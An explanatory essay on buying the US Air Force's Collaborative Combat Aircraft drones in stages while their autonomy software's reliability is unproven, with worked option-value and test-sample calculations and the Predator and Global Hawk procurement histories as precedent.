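# Staged Purchase of Autonomous Combat Aircraft Whose Reliability Is Unproven

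## What is being bought, and in what stages

A collaborative combat aircraft is an uncrewed jet that flies and fights alongside crewed fighters. A human, usually a pilot in one of those fighters, gives it a task, and software flies the aircraft and works out how to complete the task. The US Air Force has ordered two designs under its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme. The FQ-42 comes from General Atomics, whose drones have been flying for more than thirty years, and the FQ-44 comes from Anduril, a younger company that grew on venture capital. Australia, the Netherlands, Britain and the US Marine Corps are making smaller purchases.

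These buyers are spending money before anyone knows how reliable the software is. The usual response is to buy in stages: a few prototypes, then small batches, then large ones, with a chance to stop between stages. The protection this gives depends on what the buyer learns at each stage, and reliability covers several things that the buyer has to learn about separately.

### The aircraft and its two kinds of software

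*U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025), from the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress, lists the Air Force's possible missions for the aircraft: fighting other aircraft, attacking ground targets, electronic warfare (such as jamming enemy radar), targeting and reconnaissance. Older drones such as the Predator did some of this, but a crew in a ground station flew them over a radio link. A CCA can follow orders "without the need for step-by-step instructions", according to *The Department of Defense's Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. In *Everything you need to know about uncrewed collaborative combat aircraft* (2026), the European manufacturer Airbus imagines a Eurofighter pilot setting the objective while one drone attacks and others jam radar or scan the battlefield. Airbus is describing its own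 product, but the division of labour is the same as with the US aircraft.

The aircraft's low price matters as much as its lack of a pilot. Air Force officials have estimated that each will cost roughly one-third as much as a crewed fighter. Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, hoped for about $30 million or less, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants Nearly $1 Billion to Start Buying CCAs in 2027*, and in March 2026 the official in charge of fighter purchases said the programme was beating that. For comparison, one part of the 2027 budget request seeks $3.1 billion for 24 F-35 fighters, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Force Fighter Force Structure* (2026), or about $129 million each. That figure overstates the price of a bare aircraft, since such budget lines can include spare parts. The cheaper class is called "attritable", meaning cheap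 enough that a commander can accept losing some in combat, though at roughly $25 million each, probably not many.

Two separate software systems run the aircraft. Flight autonomy keeps it in the air and handles take-off, navigation and landing. Mission autonomy decides how to carry out the task, such as searching an area or holding formation. Lt. Col. Matthew Jensen, who commands the Air Force unit that experiments with these aircraft, called mission autonomy "essentially the pilot in the seat" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*.

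The Air Force deliberately keeps a fixed boundary between the mission software and the software that must be certified as safe to fly. Certification is slow and laborious, and CSIS points out that once a programme has the certificate, both the government and the company have a strong incentive to leave the code unchanged. The boundary lets engineers rewrite the mission software every few weeks without touching the certified part. In February 2026, Anduril showed that mission software could even be swapped during a flight. Its prototype, the YFQ-44A, took off, ran a set of test tasks under Shield AI's mission software, switched in the air to Anduril's own, repeated the same tasks and landed.

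### Three meanings of "reliable"

People who call a combat drone reliable may mean that it does not crash, that its software completes the task it was given, or that its weapon is not used on the wrong target. A buyer needs all three kinds of reliability, and evidence of one is little evidence of the others.

Anduril's February flight counts as one more sortie without a crash. It has to be split in two when assessing whether the software completes its task, because Shield AI's program and Anduril's each controlled part of it, and a good result for Shield AI's is not evidence that Anduril's works. The flight provided no evidence about whether a weapon would go to the right target.

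Evidence about crash risk doesn't always carry over even from one autopilot to another. General Atomics lost a YFQ-42A prototype shortly after take-off on 6 April 2026. The company attributed the crash to an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity (*YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing*, 2026). Its president, David Alexander, told Trimble (*General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, 2026) that the firm's standard autopilot had flown close to 700,000 sorties and 9.3 million hours, all on long-endurance drones that do not manoeuvre hard. A fighter needs an autopilot that can make violent turns without overstressing the airframe, so the company wrote a new one, which had about 43 flights.

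Evidence that an aircraft can complete its task is harder to gather, because only flights in which the mission software attempts that particular task count. An aircraft can fly without fault and still search the wrong valley. The evidence also goes out of date quickly. A new version of the software may be better, but nobody has yet seen it work, and the main appeal of the split design is that it allows frequent new versions.

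Failures of mission autonomy, as well as flight autonomy, can cause crashes. Jensen compares teaching mission autonomy to training a student pilot, who first learns to hold position and avoid other traffic, in *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen*, the retired general Cantwell's (2026) account of an Air Force panel. Those are mission behaviours, and a failure in either could cause a collision. The panel also stressed that every crew in a large formation, not only the pilot giving the orders, has to trust the drone to stay in its assigned block of air.

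An aircraft can do well on the other two questions and still attack the wrong target. For example, the jet flies perfectly, the software finds a vehicle matching the description, and the weapon works, but the vehicle is an ambulance. The Air Force calls these aircraft semi-autonomous, a label that US policy gives to weapons that engage only targets a human operator has selected. When a person selects the target, avoiding mistakes also depends on what the sensors show that person and how much time they have to look. Tests on a range can only partly settle the question, because they include only the decoys and bystanders that someone thought to put there. The U.S. Air Force announced weapons integration as a new phase of testing in February 2026, six months after the first prototype flew (*Collaborative Combat Aircraft program progresses through deliberate weapons integration testing*, 2026).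 Integration testing establishes that the aircraft can carry and release a weapon safely, but not that it will attack the right target for the right reason.

A commander who has bought attritable aircraft can tolerate some crashes and many abandoned searches. Strikes on the wrong people are not tolerable in the same way, however cheap the aircraft, so the third kind of reliability needs the strongest evidence. Ordinary flying produces less evidence about it than about the other two.

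### From prototype to full production

A purchase starts with prototypes. The buyer commits to a handful of aircraft and the cost of designing them, often from rival companies, and can cancel after this stage owing little. The buyer learns whether the design flies and whether the software runs on it, but not much about daily use, because the maker's own engineers are on hand to support the aircraft.

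In the next stage, engineering development, the buyer pays to turn a prototype into a design that a factory can build repeatedly, with settled drawings, tooling and suppliers. In developmental testing, engineers test the aircraft against its written specification. By the end of this stage, the buyer knows whether the design meets the specification and is largely committed to that design, since every later change means altering tools and parts as well as drawings.

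Low-rate initial production comes next, a small run that supplies aircraft for testing and lets the factory practise making them. The aircraft are bought in lots, which are batches ordered together, usually for one budget year. The Air Force requested $996.5 million for the first CCA lot in the 2027 budget, without saying how many aircraft that would buy. An analyst quoted in DefenseScoop's *Air Force wants to procure first CCA drones in 2027* (2026) expected about 30, because early aircraft cost more apiece until the factory gets better at making them. Air & Space Forces Magazine put the number nearer 40 if the price per aircraft falls below $25 million.

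At this stage the buyer makes a new kind of commitment, because it will own the aircraft whether or not they turn out well and must find them spare parts, mechanics and a base. In return it learns the real price and can begin operational testing, in which ordinary military users try the system in realistic conditions. This tends to reveal faults that never appear when specialists operate the system. Cantwell's panel similarly noted that flight tests alone do not make the CCA ready, because squadrons also need training, maintenance, and a way to find out afterwards what the software did and why.

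Two devices keep the buyer from moving automatically from one lot to the next. An option is a contract term that lets the buyer order more on agreed terms but doesn't require it to. A tenant's right to renew a lease at a fixed rent is an option, because it binds only the landlord. A gate is a decision point at which a larger order depends on stated evidence, as when a bank releases the next part of a building loan only after a surveyor reports that the roof is on. An option makes it possible to stop, but someone still has to decide in advance what result would be a reason to stop. A buyer with options but no gates may exercise them each year out of habit.

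Full-rate production is the last stage and the largest commitment. Suppliers hire workers for it, and the air force plans its squadrons around the aircraft. At this stage, the buyer mostly discovers faults that appear only once in many thousands of hours, and it discovers them when a large fleet is already in service.

The term "low-rate production" can mislead, because it describes a legal and managerial status rather than the size of an order. The F-35 did not reach full-rate production until 2024, 23 years after the contract award, and by then, on CSIS's figures, its supply chain was already sized for about 150 aircraft a year. A buyer who wants the protection of a small order therefore has to check the quantity.

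### Ordering ahead of the evidence

Building aircraft takes too long for buyers to finish each stage before starting the next. New F-35s arrive two to three years after the order, even when things go well, and building a new factory adds further delay. To have a fleet in 2030, an air force has to order much of it by 2027 or 2028. So buyers overlap the stages. Producing a system while still developing and testing it is called concurrency.

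Equipment bought before it is proven sometimes goes unused. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported in June 2026 that the Army had built nearly 10,000 augmented-reality headsets that do not meet soldiers' needs and will go into storage. The Congressional Research Service notes that technical problems made early lots of the F-35 less useful. Years earlier, a GAO director had objected to the overlap between testing and production of that aircraft, telling Congress that "they should fly before they buy", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The practice continues with the T-7 training jet, which the Air Force decided in April 2026 to begin producing although most developmental testing will not finish until April 2028, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026).

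The case for overlapping is that waiting also has drawbacks. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) puts the average time for a major US programme to deliver a first capability at over 12 years. It attributes part of that delay to a different kind of haste: 18 of 40 programmes that entered the Pentagon's fast-track route between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technology. After the April crash, Col. Timothy Helfrich, the Air Force official responsible for buying fighters, told Breaking Defense that the programme accepts "acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk", meaning that it risks money and test aircraft now to reduce the risk to combat units later.

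A better argument for this class of aircraft is that their software can improve after delivery. Helfrich's plan is to field a basic version of the mission software and keep improving it. The April crash fits this argument fairly well: General Atomics corrected the autopilot, and the prototypes were flying again on 21 May, 45 days after the accident. But the argument holds only for faults in the software. If the sensor cannot tell two kinds of vehicle apart, or the onboard computer is too small for next year's software, every aircraft already built has the fault in its hardware.

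The American orders now rest on that argument. In June 2026 the Air Force awarded engineering development and production contracts together for both aircraft, but it is due to choose a main supplier for the mission software only by summer 2027 (The Aviationist, *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*, 2026). The first FQ-44 built at Anduril's Ohio factory came off the production line in July (Ryan, *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production*, 2026). By September the Air Force wanted at least 500 of these aircraft by 2032 (Trevithick, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032 Now In USAF's Plans*, 2026).

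Extra money can expand production more easily than it can speed up learning about the software, because that learning comes from flying, which requires aircraft. Simulation provides some of this knowledge, but the Pentagon's developmental test office acknowledges in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many systems that contain AI. The buyer therefore needs a first lot partly to find out whether it should buy more. Air Force officials told the Congressional Research Service that crews could train with CCAs virtually, so the aircraft would fly less and cost less to maintain. But less flying would also produce less evidence in the years when the larger orders fall due.

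## What a small first order is worth: a worked calculation

A buyer that orders a few aircraft now and leaves the rest for later holds what economists call an option to expand. This is a type of "real option", which resembles the right to buy a share at a fixed price but applies to something like a factory, a drug or a fleet of aircraft. The buyer can order more if the news is good and owes nothing more if it is bad. Contract options are one way to secure that freedom.

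The idea is old in weapons buying. In *Application of Operations Research to Development Decisions*, Klein and Meckling (1958) argued that a developer should choose a first step that fits many possible weapons and narrow the choice as development goes on, rather than pick the best finished weapon at the outset. Both worked at RAND, a research organisation that advises the US Air Force. A short calculation can estimate what this flexibility is worth.

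### All at once, or twenty first

The figures in this example are invented, though the price is within the $5 million to $30 million range in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Revisiting Production Goals for CCA with Eye Toward ‘Scale’*. An air force wants 150 aircraft at $25 million each. If the mission autonomy works, each aircraft is worth $40 million to the force, $15 million more than it cost. If it does not, each aircraft can still do a few simple jobs and is worth $10 million, a loss of $15 million. The force thinks the autonomy has a 0.6 probability of working. All the aircraft run the same software, so the autonomy works on all of them or on none, and buying more aircraft does not spread the risk.

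If the force orders all 150 aircraft at once, the expected gain per aircraft is 0.6 × $15m − 0.4 × $15m, or $3 million, for a total of $450 million. A buyer who considered no other plan would go ahead.

Now suppose it orders 20, learns for certain whether the autonomy works, and orders the other 130 only if it does. The first 20 still bring $3 million each on average, or $60 million. The other 130 bring $15 million each with probability 0.6, and otherwise the force never buys them:

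$60m + 0.6 × 130 × $15m = $1,230m

Staging is worth $780 million more than ordering all the aircraft at once. This difference comes entirely from avoiding a 0.4 probability of losing $15 million on each of 130 disappointing aircraft.

By this calculation, a first lot of one aircraft would be better still, at $1,344 million. But the example has so far assumed that the buyer can learn enough from a single aircraft. The reason to buy 20 is that the buyer cannot.

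### What waiting costs

Staging also delays the later aircraft. This has a cost if a war comes in the meantime or the force has to keep old fighters flying to fill the gap. If that cost is $10 million for each of the 130 later aircraft, each brings $5 million instead of $15 million. The staged plan is then worth $60m + 0.6 × 130 × $5m, or $450 million, which eliminates its advantage.

Whether $10 million, two-fifths of the price of an aircraft, is realistic is a difficult military judgement. *System Acquisition Strategies* (Perry, Smith and colleagues, 1971), another RAND study, recommended separating development from production and concluded that proceeding step by step would not appreciably delay the first operational capability. This is only partly reassuring, because the date of the first capability depends on the first 20 aircraft, while the cost of delay in the example falls on the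 other 130.

A buyer who places small orders also gives up a bulk discount. The Congressional Research Service's *Multiyear Procurement (MYP) and Block Buy Contracting in Defense Acquisition* (2025) puts the potential saving from committing to several years' production at "a few or several percent". Five per cent of $25 million is $1.25 million, an eighth of the delay cost that would cancel the benefit of staging. With odds like these, a discount alone is a poor reason to commit early, though fear of a war in the next three years might be a good one.

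The calculation changes if engineers can improve the software after delivery. Suppose they could repair a disappointing aircraft so that it was worth the full $40 million. If the repair costs less than $15 million per aircraft, the aircraft is worth buying even when the autonomy fails at first, because the price and repair together come to less than $40 million. The force would then order all 150 however the first lot performed, so it would gain nothing by waiting for the results. Staging the purchase becomes worthwhile again if the fault lies in a sensor or computer that costs more than $15 million to replace, or that nobody can replace.

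### A gate that makes mistakes

No trial reveals the truth for certain. Suppose the gate after the first lot passes working software 90% of the time and failing software 30% of the time. The force orders the 130 aircraft whenever the software passes. It gains $15 million on each with probability 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54, and loses $15 million on each with probability 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.12:

$60m + 130 × $15m × (0.54 − 0.12) = $879m

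Mistakes at the gate cost $351 million compared with perfect knowledge. Two-thirds of that comes from buying aircraft whose software should have failed, and the rest from rejecting software that worked. Staging still beats ordering at once by $429 million, but a delay cost of $5 million per later aircraft now cancels that advantage, down from $10 million.

If the gate always passes, the force buys all 150 aircraft and the value is back to $450 million. The buyer gains nothing from the lots, options, review meetings and test reports. If delay has a cost, the force does worse than if it had ordered everything on the first day. A delay costing $3 million per aircraft would cancel the entire expected value of the later 130.

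A gate can end up like this without anybody intending it, for instance when the order falls due before the results arrive.

### Published option values for military purchases

Researchers have applied this reasoning to real weapons, with mixed success. In August 1986 the US Army paid three teams of companies $30 million each to build and fly rival guidance systems for what became the Javelin anti-tank missile. One missile followed a laser beam, a second sent pictures back to the gunner along an optical fibre, and a third tracked the target on its own with an infrared seeker, so the gunner could fire and take cover. Angelis, Ford and Dillard (2013), in *Real Options in Military System Acquisition*, treated the contracts as options and valued the laser contract at $92 million, the optical fibre contract at $145 million and the infrared contract at $234 million.

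The infrared figure from Angelis and colleagues shows how the method works. They assumed a 0.4 chance that development would succeed. An Army committed to the design would pay $300 million for the missiles, plus $90 million for repairs if development failed, for an average of $354 million. An Army free to cancel would pay the $300 million only if development succeeded and otherwise nothing more, for an average of $120 million. The difference of $234 million overstates the option's value, because the committed Army always ends up with a missile and the other Army has one only four times in ten. Angelis and colleagues acknowledge the underlying difficulty that a weapon's benefit is not measured in dollars. They scored effectiveness on a separate scale and used "notional" probabilities.

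The Army's cost analysis favoured the laser, but the selection board chose the infrared design, the riskiest of the three, because it wanted a gunner to be able to fire and then hide. The estimate for full-scale development then rose from $298 million over 36 months to $443 million over 54. Much of the trouble was in making enough sufficiently sensitive infrared detectors, a problem that flying a dozen or so test missiles had not revealed. Even so, soldiers went on to fire more than 1,000 of the missiles in Iraq and Afghanistan, with close to 98% reliability.

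*Real Options in Defense R&D* (Celiktas, 2016), a US Naval Postgraduate School thesis, comes closest to the CCA problem. It applies invented figures to a real project to automate part of a helicopter crew's work. The buyer can install the system in every helicopter for $250 million, or in one-tenth of them for $65 million to find out whether crews accept it. Installing it everywhere is worth $402.4 million. Starting with a tenth, with the right to expand, is worth $432.1 million, so the option adds $29.7 million.

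The gain is small because, in this example, fitting the system to the whole fleet returns $300 million on an outlay of $250 million even if crews dislike it. The gain also depends on a generous estimate. Celiktas credits a successful expansion with $1,050 million, against $850 million for a successful installation across the fleet at the start. If both figures were $850 million, starting small would be worth about $318 million, and the buyer would do better to install the system across the whole fleet at once.

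The thesis also examines an anti-jamming radio and an uncrewed ship. Postponing the radio for two years, until the enemy's jammer has appeared, turns a project not worth starting into one worth $58 million. Waiting raises the price of installing the radio from $145 million to $160 million, but the calculation includes no cost for flying two more years without it, and the aircraft example showed that such a cost can decide the answer. For the ship, the right to abandon the project after poor tests adds $6.7 million in value.

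Arnold and Vassiliou, in *A Real Options Approach to Valuing the Risk Transfer*, looked at the same flexibility from the seller's side. Under annual lots, the company does not know whether next year's order will come. A multi-year contract transfers that risk to the government, which can no longer cut the order cheaply. For a fictional programme built from real examples, with $825 million of expected profit over four lots (a present value of $630 million), they valued this transfer at $127 million, or $112 million if the government may vary the quantity by a tenth. Both work at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), which advises the Pentagon. A separate IDA document treats the commitment as a liability for the government because it limits what the government can buy later.

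The $127 million comes from the kind of formula traders use to price share options, and critics of real-options valuation object to using it this way. The formula needs a measure of how much the asset's value fluctuates, which is normally calculated from market prices, and a weapons programme has none. Arnold and Vassiliou used the contractor's share price as a stand-in, having found that it moved fairly closely with the profits of the company's defence division. But share prices also respond to interest rates, takeovers and the company's other products. Celiktas reviews many such objections and concludes that a decision tree, with stated probabilities and payoffs, suits military projects better. The aircraft example is a tree of this kind, and its weakness is that somebody has to supply the 0.6.

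Some of the enthusiasm for these methods comes from people who sell them. Mun (2017), who runs a real-options valuation firm and holds a research post at the Naval Postgraduate School, proposed in *Flexible and Adaptable Ship Options* valuing the spare room and power that designers leave in warships for later equipment. His commercial interest is a reason to check the inputs, though it doesn't make the method wrong. The method is probably soundest when used modestly. Kim, Giachetti and Park (2018), who studied the engine and transmission of South Korea's K2 tank in *Real Options Analysis for Acquisition of New Technology*, urge the buyer to value the project again at each decision phase, which at least forces someone to write down what the last phase changed.

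### What twenty aircraft can prove

The value of staging depends on how well the gate separates good software from bad, and that depends on how many relevant missions the first lot flies. Suppose the software completes a fraction R of its missions. The chance that it completes n in a row is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. If a run of n successes would be very unlikely for software as poor as R, then seeing such a run is good evidence that the software is better than R. For a confidence level C, the buyer sets Rⁿ equal to 1 − C and solves for n:

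n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

To show a success rate of at least 90% with 90% confidence, n is ln(0.1) / ln(0.9), or 21.9, so the aircraft must fly 22 missions without a failure. Software that succeeded exactly 90% of the time would manage such a run about one time in ten. If one mission fails, the requirement rises to 38 missions with no further failure. The numbers grow quickly as the standard rises:

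| Success rate to show, with 90% confidence | Missions needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11 |
| 90% | 22 |
| 95% | 45 |
| 99% | 230 |
| 99.9% | 2,302 |

A first lot can fly enough missions to meet the upper rows of this table for a few tasks. But a gate that allows no failures is harsh. Software that succeeds on 95% of missions, which most buyers would be glad to have, completes 22 missions without a failure only about a third of the time, so the buyer would reject a good aircraft about two-thirds of the time.

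Allowing a few failures works better. If "working" software succeeds in 95% of missions and "failing" software in 80%, a gate of 11 missions that tolerates one failure passes the working software 90% of the time and the failing software 32% of the time, close to the figures in the example. A gate of 20 missions that tolerates two failures passes the working software 92% of the time and the failing software 21% of the time. With those rates, the value of the staged purchase rises from about $860 million to about $981 million. The nine extra test missions therefore add about $120 million, far more than they could plausibly cost to fly.

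The same arithmetic shows why the Javelin trial left each team's true hit rate so uncertain. Each team flew over a dozen missiles and hit the target more than 60% of the time. Eight hits in 13 shots, for instance, are compatible with a true hit rate anywhere from about 32% to 86%.

The calculation assumes that the missions are independent and resemble those the aircraft will fly in service. Twenty-two searches of the same valley on clear mornings provide far less evidence of reliability than 22 searches across the terrain and weather expected in service.

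The calculation for crashes is different because it depends on the number of hours flown. If aircraft are lost at a steady rate of r per hour, the chance of losing none in T hours is e^(−rT), which falls to 5% when rT is about 3. So after T hours without a loss, the buyer can say with 95% confidence that the loss rate is below about 3/T.

Twenty aircraft flying 200 hours each give 4,000 hours. If none crashes, the buyer knows only that the rate is below 75 losses per 100,000 hours. At that rate, a fleet of 150 flying 200 hours a year each would lose about 22 aircraft a year, worth more than $550 million. Even for attritable aircraft, that is a lot to lose in peacetime. To establish a rate below 2 per 100,000 hours, at which the fleet would lose fewer than one aircraft a year, the buyer needs about 150,000 hours without a loss. The first 20 aircraft would take more than 37 years to fly that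 many hours, and the full fleet would take five.

This calculation depends on total flying hours, regardless of how many aircraft fly them. Ten aircraft flying 400 hours each give the same 4,000 hours as 20 flying 200, and the buyer commits $250 million less. Lee (1983) modelled this trade-off for RAND, varying the initial production rate, the length of the initial phase and the intensity of early operational testing. Lee favoured building slowly at first, testing and operating the early aircraft intensively, and using the results quickly.

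### When the software changes

The formulas treat the aircraft as a fixed thing that the buyer observes many times. Engineers, however, fix faults as they find them, and the aircraft at the end of a trial should be better than the one that began it. Reliability growth models try to take account of this. In 1964 James Duane, an engineer at General Electric, noticed that the failure rates of several kinds of equipment fell in a regular way as test hours built up. Larry Crow, working for the US Army, later turned the pattern into a statistical model. In that model the expected number of failures after T hours is

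N(T) = λT^β

where λ sets the general level of failures and β describes how fast things improve. If β is 1, the failure rate stays constant. If it is below 1, failures become rarer.

Suppose an aircraft type has 20 failures in its first 1,000 hours and β is 0.7. By then it fails about once every 71 hours. After 4,000 hours, the model predicts about 53 failures in total and a current rate of one every 108 hours. An average over the whole trial would give one every 76 hours, making the aircraft look less reliable than it now is.

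To rely on that prediction, the buyer has to assume that engineers find the true cause of each failure, that their repairs do not introduce new faults, and that the flying stays equally demanding. A test programme normally moves from easy tasks to hard ones, so failures may become more frequent even while the aircraft is improving. The model also needs many failures to fit the curve, so it suits abandoned missions and computer restarts, which are plentiful, but is little use for crashes, since the buyer hopes to have none.

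Mission software fits these assumptions even less well. Replacing a worn pump with a stronger one rarely affects the radar, but changing how software plans a search may alter how it avoids other aircraft. If part of the software was trained on data, retraining can also change its responses in situations that nobody was trying to improve. Strictly, a buyer who installs a new version therefore starts with no missions flown on it.

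Frequent software updates therefore leave little evidence about each version. If the 4,000 hours are a year's flying in two-hour sorties, they make 2,000 sorties. With a new version every four weeks, each version flies about 150. If those are spread over ten kinds of task, each version attempts each task about 15 times, fewer than even the 22 missions needed to show 90% success. The buyer may know very little about the version now on the aircraft, even after learning a great deal about earlier ones.

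Buyers have two ways to get more out of limited evidence. One is to give some credit for flights by an earlier version, using Bayesian statistics, in which the analyst starts with a stated degree of belief and updates it as results arrive. An analyst who starts by treating every success rate as equally likely needs 21 straight successes to be 90% sure that the rate exceeds 90%. If the previous version completed 40 missions without a failure, and the analyst counts each as a quarter of a mission on the new version, those missions count as ten successes and the new version needs only 11 more.

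The quarter is a judgement about how much the update changed, and the result depends heavily on it. If the analyst had given the old missions full credit, the new version would have passed without flying. Counting the 9.3 million hours on General Atomics' standard autopilot at even a hundredth of their value would have credited 93,000 hours to the new autopilot that failed in the April 2026 crash. Pooling works best when engineers can identify which code did not change and show that the changed code cannot affect it. The boundary between flight autonomy and mission autonomy helps, because evidence about take-off and landing remains largely valid after a mission update.

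The other way to test the software is simulation. A computer can run a new version through every earlier scenario overnight, which no squadron can do, and this is a very good way to catch updates that break something that used to work. Simulation can also find the conditions in which the software does badly, so that the buyer can use scarce flights to test those. But a million successful simulated missions show only that the software works in the simulator. If the simulated sensor works better in haze than the real one, more runs will not reveal the error. The buyer has to fly some of the same missions for real and compare the results, and can count simulated missions as evidence only for conditions like those the simulator has predicted correctly.

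### Errors too rare to count

None of these methods can establish that attacks on the wrong target are rare enough. Suppose the first lot releases 100 weapons in trials and every one goes to the right target. The rule of three applies to weapon releases as it does to hours, so the buyer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3%. In a war with 2,000 engagements, a 3% rate would mean 60 attacks on the wrong people or things. If the force will accept no more than one error in 10,000 engagements, it needs about 30,000 engagements without an error to show this with the same confidence. No first lot will produce that many, and the full fleet might not in its whole life.

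Reliability growth models cannot supply the missing evidence, because there are no failures to fit a curve to. Pooling results from earlier weapons mixes in data from different sensors and software. Simulation can produce 30,000 engagements in an afternoon, but like a test range, it includes only what its designers thought to include. An enemy will look for what they left out and use decoys to exploit it, so the error rate in a war may be much higher than in any trial.

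The option calculation leaves these errors out too. An aircraft that completes 95% of its missions counts as working and is worth $40 million, whether or not it attacks an ambulance once in 5,000 engagements. A gate based on completed missions would almost certainly pass it, and a larger first lot would not change that. The buyer has to limit the damage by restricting where and against what the aircraft may use weapons, and by deciding what a person must check before each weapon release.

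## Predator and Global Hawk: orders that ran ahead of testing

A gate can guide a purchase only if the test results arrive before the order. For the most part, the US Air Force ordered its Predator and Global Hawk drones before it had those results. Predator is a slow propeller aircraft that circles over an area and sends back video. Global Hawk is a jet with the wingspan of a small airliner, and it collects images from around 60,000 feet. Both began in the mid-1990s as technology demonstrations, in which military users tried out a few aircraft to see whether they were worth having. The Air Force liked both and moved quickly to production. Years later, after both had been used in war, the Pentagon's test office found that each fell well short of the Air Force's own requirements.

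### Predator fails its test and stays in production

General Atomics developed Predator from an earlier drone, the Gnat, and delivered the first one six months after winning the contract. The demonstration ended in 1996. The next year the Pentagon approved production and skipped engineering development, according to GAO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2006). The demonstration team had wanted to learn quickly what the aircraft could do and had put little effort into making it reliable or easy to maintain, so the Air Force later had to set up another team to work on both.

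The plan was to buy 12 Predator systems. Each had four aircraft, a ground control station, a satellite link and about 82 people, according to the U.S. Air Force's *RQ-/MQ-1 Predator Unmanned Aerial Vehicle*. In its 1998 annual report, the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) put the cost at $604.9 million for the programme and less than $3.5 million for each aircraft. The report's entry, *RQ-1A Predator Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) System*, already used the word "attritable" and gave the summer of 1999 as the start of full-rate production.

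In the operational test in October 2000, an Air Force unit with four aircraft and 58 people spent seven days in Nevada trying to keep a Predator constantly over a simulated battlefield. Bad weather grounded the aircraft three times, and they flew only about half the planned hours. Predator was required to be usefully on station 75% of the time, up to 400 nautical miles from base. The testers estimated that it could manage 60%, and only with a handover procedure that the local commander barred soon afterwards. Its errors in locating targets were about twice the permitted size. It needed preventive maintenance every 19.4 hours on average, although continuous coverage required flights of at least 20 hours.

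In its *Annual Report FY2001* (2002), DOT&E concluded that Predator was "not operationally effective or suitable" as tested. "Effective" means the system can do its missions, and "suitable" means an ordinary unit can keep it working. The Air Force's own testers agreed about the faults but called the aircraft effective, though "not without limitations and difficulties".

The verdict could not affect the original order, because the Air Force had already bought all 12 systems. Assessments between 1995 and 2000 had found many of the same faults, and the developers had not corrected them. The Air Force had this evidence but did not make any order depend on it.

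### Why commanders wanted it anyway

The Air Force had used the leftover demonstration aircraft in operations almost continuously since 1996. During the Kosovo war in 1999, it fitted a few Predators with lasers to mark targets for other aircraft's bombs. In 2001 it test-fired Hellfire missiles from Predators. The Air Force described that work as experimental, and DOT&E had seen neither the results nor a plan to buy the capability. Crews were soon firing the missiles in combat, and the Air Force added them to production aircraft, DOT&E reported in 2003.

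Much of this adaptation came from Big Safari, a small Air Force office that specialises in modifying aircraft quickly. Whittle (2022) interviewed its leading figures, and the study's foreword credits the speed to commanders who knew from experience what they needed and whom to ask. This adaptation is the best case for early fielding. The requirements written in 1997 did not call for a missile, and if the programme had waited to meet them, it would have had fewer aircraft to arm.

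DOT&E did not deny that Predator was useful. It said the aircraft did better in the field than in testing because commanders gave it jobs within its known limits and crews found ways around many of its faults. A gate based on the written requirement would have stopped Predator in 2000, while one based on whether commanders were better off with it would have let it through. The second standard seems fairer for a cheap aircraft with no rival, but it is much easier to pass, and a buyer who adopts it after a failed test can use it to justify almost any purchase.

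The Air Force also did not need the whole order to gain combat experience, since the first years of it came from a handful of demonstrators. It could probably have kept those flying, fixed the faults they revealed and ordered most of the 12 systems later. It would then have had fewer Predators when the war in Afghanistan began in October 2001, a year after the test.

### Crashes and flying hours

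Predators crashed often at first. Norris reported for the aviation news site FlightGlobal that a Pentagon reliability study found 34 serious Predator accidents per 100,000 flight hours, compared with 3.35 for the F-16 fighter. By March 2002 about 20 Predators had been lost, the equivalent of five complete systems. An Air Force official told Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *The Little Predator That Could*, that most of those went down over enemy territory.

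In fiscal year 2011, the Air Force's remotely piloted aircraft had 13 serious accidents, a rate of 3.83 per 100,000 hours. An analyst quoted in the Air Force Safety Center's *Safety at center of growing RPA requirement* attributed the decline to better pilot training and changes to the airframe. The comparison somewhat overstates Predator's improvement, because the later figure includes Global Hawks and Reapers, newer designs with backup systems that Predator lacked. The Air Force also raised the damage threshold for a serious accident from $1 million to $2 million, although a destroyed aircraft counted under either rule.

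Even so, the improvement was real, and it took a lot of flying. Predator and its successor took from 1995 until early 2006 to log 120,000 hours between them. War then increased the pace. According to company figures in Shephard Media's *US Air Force Predators achieve 500,000 Flight Hours*, by the time Air Force Predators passed 500,000 hours, 87% of them in combat, the type was flying nearly 20,000 hours a month and General Atomics was about to deliver the 200th. At the early accident rate, 500,000 hours would have brought about 170 serious accidents. No test programme would have paid for that much flying, so some of what was learned could only have come from a fleet in service.

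### Global Hawk: a new design in the middle of the order

Global Hawk's purchase started more cautiously. Contractors built seven demonstrators, three of which crashed. Norris gives three losses in 3,308 hours, or 91 per 100,000 hours, though with so few losses the true rate could have been anywhere from about 19 to 265. DOT&E judged the aircraft "potentially" effective and suitable but listed many things to improve. On a trial deployment to Australia in 2001, it completed 13 of 14 planned flights, but its sensors repeatedly failed and took about 20 minutes to restart. Company engineers and operators were in the control station for every flight.

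In March 2001 the Pentagon approved engineering development of the Global Hawk together with low-rate production of six aircraft, the first of 63. These would closely resemble the demonstrators. Production would take about 20 years, with better sensors added as they became ready. The average cost was $85.6 million per aircraft, including a share of development.

The Pentagon abandoned that plan a year later. It wanted one aircraft that could take pictures and intercept signals on the same flight, and another with an advanced radar, and those sensors needed a bigger airframe. The new model, the RQ-4B, would carry 3,000 pounds instead of 2,000, on wings almost 15 feet longer. Because it kept the old engine, it could stay at 60,000 feet for only four hours, down from 14. The Pentagon changed the order to seven of the original model and 44 of the new one, and raised low-rate production from six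 aircraft to 20. Nobody had built a prototype of the RQ-4B, and neither the signals sensor nor the radar was finished.

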